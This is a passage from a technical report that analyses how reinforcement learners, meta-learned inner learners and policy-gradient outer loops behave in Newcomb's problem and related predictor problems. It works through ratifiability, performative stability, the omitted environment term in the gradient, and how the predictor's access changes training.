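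- A policy π is **strongly ratifiable** if every action it uses in a state has the highest q_π of all the actions available there.
- It is **weakly ratifiable** if all the actions it uses in a state have the same q_π. An action it never uses may be better.

Their main theorem has two conditions. The agent must be greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of taking an action with the highest estimated value approaches 1. Its estimates must also be accurate in the limit, meaning that if the policy converges to some π, the estimates converge to q_π. Under these conditions, if the agent's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable on the states the agent visits infinitely often.

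To see why, suppose the policy in Newcomb's problem settled at *p* = 0.3. Accurate estimates would approach 3 for one-boxing and 8 for two-boxing. A learner that becomes greedy would then one-box less and less, so *p* would approach 0 instead of staying at 0.3. The same argument rules out every other *p* above 0. At *p* = 0 the estimates are 0 and 5, so the greedy choice is to two-box, which the policy already does.

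Bell and colleagues also prove that the estimates of Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, a close variant, are accurate in the limit under four conditions. The process must be continuous, and the agent must store a separate value for each state and action, try every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates. For a neural network, accuracy has to be assumed, but the theorem applies wherever the estimates are accurate. If they are accurate only for the actions that the agent keeps trying, the limit policy need only be weakly ratifiable.

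Every continuous process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but that policy need not be good. In one of their examples, two actions give rewards of −100(*x* − ½)² + 1 and −100(*x* − ½)², where *x* is the probability of taking the first. Both rewards fall as *x* moves away from ½, and the best policy has *x* = 0.505. But the first action's reward is always 1 higher than the second's, so the best policy isn't even weakly ratifiable. The policy of always taking the first action is strongly ratifiable, but its reward is −24, compared with an expected reward of about 0.5 for the best policy.

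Performative reinforcement learning, in which deploying a policy changes the environment, uses a closely related notion. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it induces. Rival policies are evaluated in that same environment, so a rival "does not receive its own performative effect" (Mandal 2026, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*). This is the same comparison that defines causal character, applied to whole policies. A performatively optimal policy has the highest return when each policy is evaluated in the environment it induces, so it corresponds to the ex ante optimal policy. Earlier algorithms targeted stable policies, which *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as suboptimal. In Newcomb's problem, the stable policy earns 5 and the optimal one earns 10.

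### Death in Damascus and other tests

In Death in Damascus, an agent must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to the city where he expects to find the agent. Bell and colleagues let Death choose each city with the same probability as the agent's policy does. The agent gets 10 for escaping and 0 for dying. If the agent stays with probability *d*, staying has an expected payoff of 10(1 − *d*) and fleeing 10*d*. The two are equal only at *d* = ½, which is therefore the only strongly ratifiable policy. It also maximizes the agent's average payoff, 20*d*(1 − *d*).

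In an asymmetric version, the agent earns 5 instead of 0 for meeting Death in Aleppo. If the agent flees to Aleppo with probability *a*, fleeing earns 10 − 5*a* on average and staying earns 10*a*, so both options earn the same at *a* = 2/3. The agent's overall average earnings, 20*a* − 15*a*², are also highest at *a* = 2/3.

Two further problems are games against an opponent who samples actions from the agent's own policy. In the first, a coordination game, each player receives 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. The second is a loss-averse form of rock-paper-scissors in which the agent receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss.

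| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies and their average earnings | Best policy and its average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box: 5 | Always one-box: 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Mix evenly: 5 | The same |
| Asymmetric version | Aleppo with probability 2/3: 6.67 | The same |
| Coordination game | Always A: 2; always B: 1; A with probability 1/3: 0.67 | Always A: 2 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Mix evenly: −3 | Always the same action: 0 |

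Being causal thus lowers a learner's reward in some of these problems but not in others. The table lists only the policies a learner could converge to, and some learners never converge. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward except in a small fraction ε of trials, when it tries another. It never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge in Death in Damascus if it explores forever. With ε = 0.01, its policy is nearly deterministic at every moment, and it earns about 0.2 per trial, whereas even mixing would earn 5.

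A softmax learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the estimated value and β is a temperature. As the temperature falls, the learner becomes greedier. Bell and colleagues ran such a learner on the asymmetric problem with temperature n^(−c) on trial n, for a range of cooling rates c. They counted a run as converged if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 trials. Always going to Aleppo would give an estimate of 5, and the ratifiable mixture gives 6.67. Over at least 20,000 runs per cooling rate, the learner reliably found the mixture if it cooled slowly enough, and the plot of success rate against c bends sharply at c = 0.5.

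Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only strongly ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, but a softmax learner close to that policy learns to play less evenly. They proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. They had no proof for loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, but their simulated learners kept cycling. A learner that has mostly played rock finds that paper earns the most reward and moves to paper, and then scissors earns the most. In the ε-greedy runs, the cycles got longer and longer.

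### When the learner never settles

The requirement that the policy converges matters even in Newcomb's problem. Consider an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, whose current estimates are 9.9 for one-boxing and 9.6 for two-boxing. It usually one-boxes, so the predictor nearly always fills the box. About once in 100 trials it explores by two-boxing and earns 14.9 on average, which raises that estimate to about 10.1 and switches its policy to two-boxing. The predictor reads the new policy before the next trial and leaves the box empty, so two-boxing yields about 5. The estimate then drops back to 9.6, and the learner returns to one-boxing.

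If this cycle continues, the learner one-boxes in roughly 98% of trials and earns about 9.9 per trial. This is consistent with the theorem because the policy never converges. A further result from Bell and colleagues, on the frequencies of actions when policies do not converge, allows for this case. An action can become rare in the long run even though it looks attractive whenever the learner explores it, provided that it yields less reward than the usual action once the learner adopts it. The outcome also depends on the initial estimates. If the same learner starts with estimates of 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, it will very probably keep two-boxing, because the box is nearly always empty when it occasionally tries one-boxing.

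The cycle depends on stale estimates. The estimate for two-boxing stays near 10, although two-boxing pays about 15 when the learner prefers one-boxing and about 5 when it prefers two-boxing. Mandal analyses a learner that avoids this problem by using Hedge, a rule that keeps a running total of each action's value under the policies followed so far and gives exponentially more probability to actions with higher totals. Mandal measures instability as the average gain available from switching actions while the environment stays as it was. In Newcomb's problem, switching to constant two-boxing gains 5*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of one-boxing. Mandal proves that a version of Hedge drives this measure to zero at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds, without assuming continuity or requiring the policy to converge. A Hedge learner must therefore two-box almost all the time in the long run,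 whereas the cycling learner's instability is about 4.9.

### A value learner inside one lifetime

An inner learner has only one lifetime. Suppose a lifetime consists of 100 trials of Newcomb's problem, divided into five blocks of 20. The inner learner uses a softmax policy, which it keeps constant within each block. After each block, it estimates the value of each action from that block and updates its policy at a lower temperature. It starts with no preference, so *p* = 0.5. Before each trial, the predictor computes the current *p* from the weights and the context. With average payoffs in place of random ones, the lifetime goes as follows.

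| Block | Temperature | Probability of one-boxing | Average pay for one-boxing | Average pay for two-boxing | Average earnings per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

After the first block, the gap between the actions is 5, which at temperature 10 gives a one-boxing probability of 1/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.38. The gap stays at 5 in every later block. Each update correctly reflects which action paid more in the preceding block, yet the learner's earnings fall from 7.5 to 5 per trial. It earns about 623 over its lifetime, compared with 1,000 for a constant one-boxer and 500 for a constant two-boxer, and it beats the two-boxer only because it is slow to learn that two-boxing pays more.

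From within the lifetime, this looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which both machines are wearing out. But the context contains evidence of what is really happening, since blocks with more one-boxing earned more overall. A learner that compares actions within each block doesn't use that evidence. To use it, the learner would have to compare whole blocks and treat the policy it followed in each as its choice.

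### Learning from what has worked

This difference explains an apparent conflict in the literature. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers a learner that faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats whatever was followed by high rewards, a principle psychologists call the law of effect. The paper shows that this principle leads to the choices that evidential decision theory recommends. Reinforcement learning also repeats actions that were followed by high rewards, so one might expect a Q-learner to one-box.

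The result depends on whether the learner counts a whole policy or a single action as what it did. Learners in studies that reach the evidential conclusion usually assign values to whole policies, whereas those in the theorem of Bell and colleagues select policies but assign values to actions. Suppose a learner values policies, and one-boxing throughout a block has earned it 10 per trial while two-boxing throughout a block has earned it 5. The law of effect then favours one-boxing. If a learner instead records only single actions drawn from a policy with *p* = 0.5, it records 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, so the law of effect favours two-boxing, although the predictor and the payoffs are the same.

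The infra-Bayesian agent from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* compares policies. It calculates what each policy on a list of candidates would earn if the predictor read that policy, then selects the best one and draws an action from it. The agent behaves optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus. The researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it does not have to discover how the predictor works. Bell and colleagues mention that an agent might learn such comparisons using recent algorithms for ordinary problems that estimate expected return as a function of the policy. In principle, this would avoid the failures of action values.

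Selection between agents can have the same effect as learning about policies. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) presents a model in which predictors observe what type of decision-maker they face, and evolution favours the type that takes its own predictability into account and one-boxes. An outer loop that compares lifetime returns resembles this kind of selection. For the inheritance argument, the question is how the inner learner behaves with its weights fixed.

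### The premises of the inheritance argument

The argument's first premise is that meta-training tends to install TD-like inner learners. The evidence for in-context TD concerns the estimation of state values, which leaves a gap in the argument. Newcomb's problem has a single state, whose value under a policy is the policy's average earnings, 5 + 5*p*, which rises with one-boxing. A network that estimates this value does not compare actions, so it has no causal character for a later choice to inherit. Wang, Blaser and colleagues chose to study value estimation because researchers commonly regard it as the first step towards understanding control. But whether a learner holds its policy fixed depends on the second step, when the network turns values into choices.

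An actor-critic learner shows how that second step can give learning a causal character. It raises the probability of an action when the reward exceeds the estimated state value. At *p* = 0.5 the state value is 7.5. One-boxing has an average reward of 5, which is 2.5 below the state value, and two-boxing has an average reward of 10, which is 2.5 above it. The learner therefore shifts towards two-boxing even though its value estimate is correct for the whole policy. Liang and Lai trained transformers to imitate such updates, so those transformers inherit this way of comparing actions.

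The argument does not depend on TD in the outer loop, since Wang, Chandra and Zhang also obtained in-context TD with Monte Carlo training. It doesn't need TD in the inner learner either. The bandit algorithms UCB and Thompson sampling also estimate a payoff for each action as if it were a fixed property of that action. A Bayes-optimal inner learner would do the same if its training tasks never included a predictor, because nothing in training would have taught it that payoffs depend on its own policy. Any of these learners would lean towards two-boxing after the first block in the example. A weaker premise, that meta-training without predictors tends to produce learners that value actions separately, has better support than the original one. It doesn't cover training in which predictors are common, where the outer loop could reward a network for noticing the pattern across blocks.

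The second premise, that TD learning compares actions with the policy held fixed, is correct when the learner uses action values and the predictor reads only the policy. The conclusion that such learners two-box also requires the theorem's conditions, which an inner learner may not meet.

One difficulty is that the inner learner's estimates may be inaccurate. The convergence proof of Xie, Chen and colleagues for transformers with standard attention requires a fixed policy, a context in which every state appears, and growing context length and depth. An inner learner facing a predictor changes the quantities it is estimating whenever it changes its policy, and the ε-greedy example shows that old estimates can keep it one-boxing. The learner may also have too little time to converge. Bell and colleagues found convergence slow for such simple problems and gave their softmax learners 5,000 trials,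 whereas the bandit lifetimes in the early meta-learning experiments ran from five pulls to 500. The drift begins with the first update, but a short lifetime can end before the learner loses much reward to it.

Exploration is the condition most likely to fail. The theorem's strong form assumes that the learner keeps trying every action. In Liang and Lai's system, an ε-greedy rule outside the transformer handles exploration. A network trained on lifetime return has to explore on its own, and exploring near the end of a lifetime doesn't increase that return, because too few trials remain to use what it finds. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' eleven-arm network used one pull to get information and the remaining four on the arm it had identified.

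Without continued exploration, only weak ratifiability is guaranteed, and every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including constant one-boxing. Suppose a purely greedy TD learner starts with an estimate of 6 for one-boxing and 4 for two-boxing. Its *p* is 1 from the first trial, so the box is full, it earns 10, and its estimate for one-boxing rises. It never tries two-boxing and earns 100 over ten trials. If the starting estimates are swapped, the same learner always two-boxes, because its estimate for two-boxing falls towards 5 but stays above 4. It earns 50 over ten trials. Both learners use the same update rule and compare actions with the policy held fixed. They differ only in their initial estimates, which the outer loop can change because the network's weights determine them.

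However, such a learner can stop one-boxing if it can estimate the value of two-boxing without trying it. A network can do this if it has learned from other tasks that the second box always adds 5. In front of a full box, it would estimate that two-boxing is worth 15, and a greedy learner with that estimate switches to two-boxing on the next trial.

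## What the outer loop's gradient contains

The selection argument assumes that the outer loop scores whole inner procedures by the returns they earn. The objective does this, since it is the expected return over a lifetime, averaged over tasks. But the outer loop can only estimate the objective's gradient from a sample of lifetimes. When a predictor reads the weights, the usual estimate omits part of the gradient, and in Newcomb's problem this omission reverses the direction of training.

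### The objective and the usual estimate

When the environment contains a predictor that reads the network's weights, those weights affect the return through both the network's actions and the predictor's predictions. Let V(θ, φ) be the expected lifetime return when a network with weights θ acts while the predictor reads weights φ. In training, the predictor reads the weights of the network that is acting, so the objective is J(θ) = V(θ, θ). By the chain rule, its gradient is the sum of two partial derivatives, one for each argument of V.

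The same split shows up in the probability of a lifetime τ, which is

P_θ(τ) = P(task) × Π π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) T_θ(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ),

where hₜ is the context at step t, aₜ the action, sₜ₊₁ the next state and T_θ the environment's transition probability, which may depend on the weights. The objective is the sum of P_θ(τ) G_θ(τ) over all lifetimes, where G_θ(τ) is the return. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, differentiating gives

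∇J = E[G Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ)] + E[G Σ ∇log T_θ(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) + ∇G_θ(τ)].

The expectation on the left is the score-function gradient, which makes actions more probable in proportion to the return that accompanied them. The expectation on the right is the environment term, the weights' direct effect on transitions and rewards.

Standard derivations drop the environment term. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the environment's factors do not depend on θ and so vanish from the gradient, and *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) explicitly sets the gradients of the starting distribution and the transitions to zero. This is correct in an ordinary environment, and it is the method's main attraction because the trainer needs no model of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* can therefore recommend the same estimator for a black-box simulator, a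 physical robot or a model of human preferences. If the black box reads the weights, the assumption that its factors do not depend on θ fails, but the training code runs exactly as before.

*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) traces the score-function method to work from the 1960s. If the performance function itself depends on the parameters, the paper corrects for this by adding that function's own gradient. Trainers omit this term because they assume it is zero.

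### Minus five and plus ten

In a single trial of Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability with which the network one-boxes and *q* the probability with which the predictor fills the box. The expected return is

V(*p*, *q*) = *p* × 10*q* + (1 − *p*)(5 + 10*q*) = 5 + 10*q* − 5*p*.

Its derivative with respect to *p* is −5 and its derivative with respect to *q* is +10. Because the predictor sets *q* equal to *p*, the true gradient is +5, in agreement with the policy's earnings of 5 + 5*p*. The score-function gradient is −5 at every *p*. An outer loop that follows it moves the network towards two-boxing, and the expected return falls as training proceeds. (The numbers can differ for a predictor that knows the network's random seed.)

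A sample of trials shows how the estimate goes wrong. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so that all four combinations of action and box are equally likely, and the outer loop credits each action with its return minus the average of 7.5. Subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

| Action | Opaque box | Return | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Full | 10 | +2.5 |
| One-box | Empty | 0 | −7.5 |
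| Two-box | Full | 15 | +7.5 |
| Two-box | Empty | 5 | −2.5 |

One-boxing trials have an average credit of −2.5 and two-boxing trials +2.5, so the estimate favours two-boxing. The data also show that trials with a full box average +5 and trials with an empty box −5, but the estimator treats the box's contents as independent of the weights. A trainer who knew that the weights also set the probability of a full box could apply the same method to the box's contents and recover the missing +10.

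Scoring whole lifetimes does not correct the estimate. Lin, Zhu and colleagues score each lifetime against its group's average, but one set of weights generates the whole group, and a predictor that reads those weights before a trial treats every member alike. The method therefore compares only lifetimes of the same learner. A constant one-boxer that earns 100 over ten trials and a learner that earns 55 by drifting into two-boxing have different weights, so the method never compares their scores. An outer loop based on TD learning has the same bias, since it values one-boxing at 10*p* and two-boxing at 5 + 10*p*.

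The strength of the training signal also depends on the network's starting policy. If the network computes *p* from an adjustable preference with a softmax, the expected change in that preference is proportional to −5*p*(1 − *p*). This is −1.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about −0.05 at *p* = 0.99. A network that starts out one-boxing almost every time therefore moves away from that policy slowly, and one that never tries two-boxing doesn't move away from it at all.

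One early experiment agrees in direction with the calculation's prediction. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that a language model, Kimi K2.6, favoured causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning on a game in which a player faces its own copy. However, a model's view of decision theory is only loosely connected to the choices it makes when facing a predictor, and the result alone cannot show that the missing gradient term caused the change.

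### Stable and optimal policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, defined the stable and optimal policies that the previous section compared with ratifiable and ex ante optimal ones. In this report's notation, an optimal policy maximises V(π, π), and a policy π is stable if no π′ makes V(π′, π) larger than V(π, π).

Their own example has one state and two actions. A policy takes action *a* with probability *x* and action *b* otherwise. For some small positive ε, the reward is ½ − ε*x* for *a* and ½ + ε*x* for *b*. Always taking *b* is stable and gives an average reward of ½ per step. Setting *x* = ¼ raises the average to ½ + ε/8. At that better policy, the reward for *b* is still ε/2 higher than for *a*, so the score-function gradient is −ε/2. The environment term is +ε/2, because raising *x* increases the reward for *b* and reduces the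 reward for *a* equally, and the policy takes *b* three times as often. The two terms cancel, so the true gradient is zero. The score-function gradient is zero only at *x* = 0, the stable policy.

Mandal and colleagues studied repeated retraining, in which the learner finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment respond, and starts again. In Newcomb's problem, this leads to two-boxing after one round. They proved that retraining converges to a stable solution if a penalty term in the objective is strong enough relative to how sensitive the environment is to the policy. They proved a similar result, under stricter conditions, for a learner that takes a single gradient step in the current environment each round. An outer loop that uses the score-function gradient does something very similar. It collects data in the environment that the current weights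 induce, takes one step as though that environment were fixed, and repeats.

More recently, Mandal showed that the gradient with the environment held fixed offers no improvement exactly when the policy is locally stable. This condition weights the possible gain in each state by how often the current policy visits that state. In Newcomb's problem, among policies described by their action probabilities, only always two-boxing meets this condition. A flat training curve is therefore poor evidence that the outer loop has found the inner learner with the highest return.

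### Algorithms that include the environment term

The most direct remedy is to compute the missing term. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the policy gradient theorem for environments that respond to the policy. Its gradient adds terms for the changes in transition probabilities and rewards to the usual policy term. In Newcomb's problem, the policy term is −5. The +10 appears in the reward term if the model uses average payoffs, and in the transition term if it represents the full or empty box as a state.

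They also split the difference between any two policies into a part due to the change in behaviour and a part due to the environment's response. Moving from constant two-boxing to constant one-boxing changes the return by

V(1, 1) − V(0, 0) = [V(1, 0) − V(0, 0)] + [V(1, 1) − V(1, 0)] = −5 + 10.

One-boxing in front of an empty box loses 5, and the predictor's response then adds 10. An algorithm that searches for a stable policy counts only the loss.

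The main form of the theorem multiplies the transition term by the advantage, the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the value of the state. Read literally, this removes the term, because an exact advantage depends only on the current state and action, and for any given state and action the gradient of the log transition probability averages to zero over the possible next states. The derivation in the paper's appendix retains the effect because it starts from the return of the whole trajectory, which depends on the next state. PePG, the algorithm built on the theorem, also retains it because it estimates advantages from sampled returns.

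Basu and colleagues tested PePG on an eight-by-eight grid in which one agent proposes moves and another may override them. The second agent responds to the first agent's policy, so the first agent's environment depends on that policy. Over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds, PePG's average value rose from around 0 to about 18, and a version with a bonus for random behaviour reached about 11. The retraining method of Mandal and colleagues stayed near 0, and a later variant that reuses data from earlier deployments did not improve notably. The retraining method's policy hardly changed between iterations, so it had achieved the stability it was designed for.

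The size of PePG's lead is hard to interpret. The paper lists a cost of at most 0.5 for entering a cell and 0.05 for an override, and with a discount factor of 0.9 such costs could not total more than 5.5 in either direction. The convergence guarantee is also loose. For the class of environments that Basu and colleagues analyse most closely, PePG comes within a fixed gap of the optimum of order 1/(1 − γ), which is about as large as the returns themselves. The gradient theorem matters more for the selection argument than the experiment or the guarantee, because it shows what ordinary training omits.

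PePG also needs to know how transitions and rewards change with the weights. A trainer who wrote the predictor could work this out. Somebody who trains against an unknown predictor could not, but could still measure how the return responds to a change of policy. This is the approach of Chen and Huang in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Their estimator shifts the policy slightly in a random direction *u*, evaluates the shifted policy in the environment that it induces, does the same for a shift in the opposite direction, and averages

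[V(π + δ*u*, π + δ*u*) − V(π − δ*u*, π − δ*u*)] *u* / 2δ

over many directions, with a scaling factor equal to the number of dimensions in which the policy can vary. Such a method is called zeroth-order because it uses only values of the objective and no derivatives. In Newcomb's problem, a policy with *p* = 0.6 earns 8 and one with *p* = 0.4 earns 7. The difference of 1 over a distance of 0.2 gives the true gradient, +5.

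Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time if a bonus for randomness is strong enough relative to the environment's sensitivity. Their experiment is weaker evidence about the environment term than its training curves suggest. It used five states and four actions, and the reward for an action was the policy's probability of taking it. Repeated retraining started from the uniform policy and stayed there, while the new algorithm improved. But all four actions play the same role in this environment, so by symmetry the true gradient at the uniform policy is zero too. The new algorithm leaves the uniform policy because its update moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whichever action looks best, however small the estimated advantage. Without the bonus for randomness, always taking the same action is both stable and optimal, so retraining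 from another starting point might have found it.

### Perturbing whole weight vectors

Evolution strategies apply the zeroth-order idea to the weights of a network. The outer loop keeps a central weight vector θ, adds random noise to make many copies, runs each copy for a lifetime and moves θ towards the copies that earned more. If a copy has weights θ + σ*z*, where *z* is standard Gaussian noise and σ its scale, the update follows

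(1/σ) E[J(θ + σ*z*) *z*],

which is the exact gradient of the average return of the noisy copies.

This is also a score-function gradient, but the random choice it scores is the draw of a weight vector. *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* (2020) uses the same technique for a different purpose. The action probabilities in its bandit algorithm were too hard to differentiate, so it treats the randomly drawn parameters as a pseudo-action and credits them with the reward. A weight-reading predictor responds to the copy that acts, so its response is part of the reward for drawing that copy. Once the outer loop has drawn a copy, the environment no longer depends on the central weights, so the assumption behind the score-function method holds.

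This result holds only if the predictor reads the noisy copy. Suppose the predictor instead reads the central weights, with *p* = 0.5, while the copies one-box with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Both copies then face a box that is full half the time. The first earns 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 and the second earns 5 + 5 − 2 = 8, so the estimated gradient is again −5. The outer loop therefore has to give every candidate its own predictor, or at least its own prediction.

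The same condition applies to any procedure that compares separately trained networks, such as keeping the best of several training runs or breeding from the most successful members of a population. These procedures score whole inner learners, in the sense used in the selection argument. They can also respond to the effect when a policy-gradient method trains each network, although that training steadily pushes in the other direction.

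Getting a gradient that is exact in expectation takes many policy evaluations. Chen and Huang's experiment used 1,000 random directions at each of 401 iterations, or about 800,000 evaluations, for a policy with only 15 free parameters. The score-function gradient is popular for large networks partly because every sampled action provides information about how to change all the weights. An outer loop that includes the environment term without knowing the predictor has to give up much of that efficiency.

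### What memory across trials adds

The calculations so far treat each trial of Newcomb's problem separately. Within a lifetime the trials are connected, because the inner learner's context contains its earlier choices, and its later behaviour can depend on them. The score-function gradient credits an action with the rewards that follow it, including those in later trials. If a choice in one trial changes the learner's later behaviour and the predictor's forecast of it, the gradient estimate includes that effect.

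Consider an inner learner that one-boxes until it has once two-boxed, and two-boxes ever after. (Game theorists call this pattern a grim trigger.) The predictor reads the weights and the context before every trial, so it fills the box while the record is clean and leaves it empty afterwards. After each trial, the lifetime continues with probability *g*. Two-boxing on a clean record pays 15 instead of 10, a gain of 5. Every later trial then pays 5 instead of 10, a loss of 5 each time. The expected number of later trials is *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …, which equals *g*/(1 − *g*). One-boxing is therefore at least as good when

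5*g*/(1 − *g*) ≥ 5, that is, when *g* ≥ ½.

| Continuation probability | Expected later trials | Expected total from one-boxing throughout | Expected total from two-boxing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 16.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 100 | 60 |

When *g* is above one half, the standard estimator supports one-boxing without any environment term. If the outer loop also discounts rewards by a factor γ from one trial to the next, γ*g* replaces *g* in this condition. If the outer loop credits actions only with rewards from the same trial, this support disappears.

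The threshold of one half applies to a learner that is nearly certain to one-box while its record is clean. If it one-boxes only with probability *p*, a clean record is worth less, because the learner may spoil it later. Let U be the expected future return with a clean record minus the expected future return with a spoiled one. The current trial contributes 5*p* to this difference, and with probability *gp* the learner reaches another trial with a clean record, so U = 5*p* + *gp*U, or U = 5*p*/(1 − *gp*). One-boxing gives up 5 now and preserves an expected *g*U, so the estimate favours it only when *g*U is at least 5, which requires *gp* to be at least ½.

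A network that starts training at *p* = 0.5 fails this condition for every *g* below 1, and standard training pushes it towards two-boxing. With *g* = 0.9, training pushes towards one-boxing once *p* exceeds 0.56. The objective always rises with *p*, with slope 5/(1 − *gp*)², so a complete gradient would lead to one-boxing from any starting point, whereas the outcome with the standard estimator depends on the initial weights.

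The learner doesn't need to be as unforgiving as a grim trigger. If it one-boxes almost always, and one lapse lowers its probability of one-boxing by *d* in every later trial, it earns 5*d* less in each of those trials. One-boxing then breaks even at *d* = (1 − *g*)/*g*, which is 0.11 when *g* is 0.9. But the learner's choices must depend to some extent on its past ones. The learner that most resembles one committed in advance one-boxes with the same high probability whatever it has done before. A lapse doesn't reduce its later earnings, so the standard estimator favours two-boxing at every value of *g*, even if the learner has memory.

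### A known last trial

Meta-learning experiments often give every lifetime the same length, as Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues did with their 100 pulls on two slot machines. A network with memory can then learn to count trials and treat the last one differently. Suppose each lifetime has ten trials. Two-boxing in the tenth gains 5 and can't reduce earnings in a later trial, so the score-function gradient pushes the learner towards two-boxing there. Once the learner always two-boxes in the tenth trial, the predictor leaves the box empty in that trial whatever the record, and the learner's total earnings drop from 100 to 95.

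The learner will now earn 5 in the tenth trial whatever it does in the ninth, so two-boxing in the ninth gains 5 without reducing later earnings. Training removes one-boxing from the ninth trial, then from the eighth, and so on back to the first. Each change appears to gain 5 if the predictor's forecast stays fixed, but actually lowers the total by 5. The learner ends up with a total of 50.

The unravelling happens only if the learner distinguishes the trials. If the network used a single probability of one-boxing for all ten, close to 1 while the record is clean, a lapse would on average come before 4.5 further trials. It would gain 5 but lose 22.5, so the estimate would support one-boxing. Training may also end before the unravelling reaches the early trials, because behaviour in each trial changes only after behaviour in the next one has changed. Ending the trials at random, with a high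 probability of continuing after each one, avoids the problem because no trial is known to be the last.

The same pattern appears in philosophical work on human choice. David Lewis showed that Newcomb's problem can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One-boxing corresponds to cooperating. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, builds on Lewis's result. He concludes from the theory of repeated games that one should take one box if the problem recurs indefinitely and both boxes if it occurs once, so causal decision theorists are right about the single case.

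Causal decision theory can recommend one-boxing in the repeated case because today's choice helps cause later predictions. The choice enters the context, the context changes what the learner will do, and the predictor reads both before the next trial. A learner can hold today's prediction fixed, compare its options only by their effects and still take one box. It doesn't need to choose a policy in advance or be willing to give up a gain that is already certain. In a trial it recognises as the last, the same learner takes both boxes, whereas the ex ante optimal policy still takes one.

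## How the predictor's access changes what training sees

In the calculations so far, the predictor works out the network's probability of one-boxing, *p*, from the weights before each trial. It could instead watch past choices, know which random number the network is about to draw, or run a copy of the network. Most of these differences leave a policy's average earnings unchanged, but they can reverse the direction of training.

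The table uses the same payoffs as before, 10 and 5. The push is the outer loop's estimate of the gradient of return with respect to *p*, so a negative push moves the network towards two-boxing.

| How the predictor gets its forecast | What the estimate credits to one-boxing | Push | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from past choices | −5 now, up to +10 through later boxes | −5 to +5 | Same as the push |
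| Reads the action probabilities from the weights | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| Knows the weights and the random seed | 10 for one-boxing against 5 for two-boxing | +5 | +5 |
| Runs the network, and training counts the run as a step | +10 for the simulated choice, −5 for the real one | +5 | +5 |
| Runs the network, and training ignores the run | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| Is differentiable, and training passes gradients through it | −5 through the action, +10 through the predictor | +5 | +5 |

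A policy earns 5 + 5*p* on average in every row except the first. Two outer loops could therefore train the same network on problems with the same average returns and move it in opposite directions.

### Foreseeing the action, or differentiating the forecast

A network outputs probabilities, and a sampler draws the action using a pseudo-random number generator. A predictor that knows the weights and the generator's seed can work out the action in advance. The box is therefore full exactly when the network one-boxes, so one-boxing always yields 10 and two-boxing always yields 5. The weights affect the reward only through the action, so the environment term is zero and the standard estimate is complete. A TD learner inside the network would also learn to one-box here, so one-boxing against this predictor is poor evidence that a network has anything like a commitment.

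If the predictor foresees the action with accuracy α, the expected reward is 10α for one-boxing and 5 + 10(1 − α) for two-boxing. The push is then 20α − 15, which is +3 at 90% accuracy and zero at the earlier threshold of 75%. But accuracy alone does not determine the push. Suppose a network has *p* = 0.95, and the predictor has access to this number but no information about the seed. If it fills the box with probability 0.95, its forecast matches the action in about 90% of trials, yet the push is −5, because whether the box is filled doesn't depend on which action the sampler draws.

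If the predictor is differentiable, the outer loop can also use gradients that pass through it. Suppose the predictor is a neural network that receives the agent's weights and outputs the probability *q* of filling the box. The trainer can use the expected payoff, 10*q*, in place of a random full or empty box, and calculate how *q* changes with each weight. The total push is −5 + 10 × d*q*/d*p*, which is +5 if *q* always equals *p*. A predictor could output the correct *q* for the current weights but still have a slope d*q*/d*p* near zero, for instance because it had learned from a set of nearly identical networks. The push would then be about −5. Training code that blocks gradients between agent and environment, as ordinary reinforcement learning code does, has the same effect.

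### Learning from past choices

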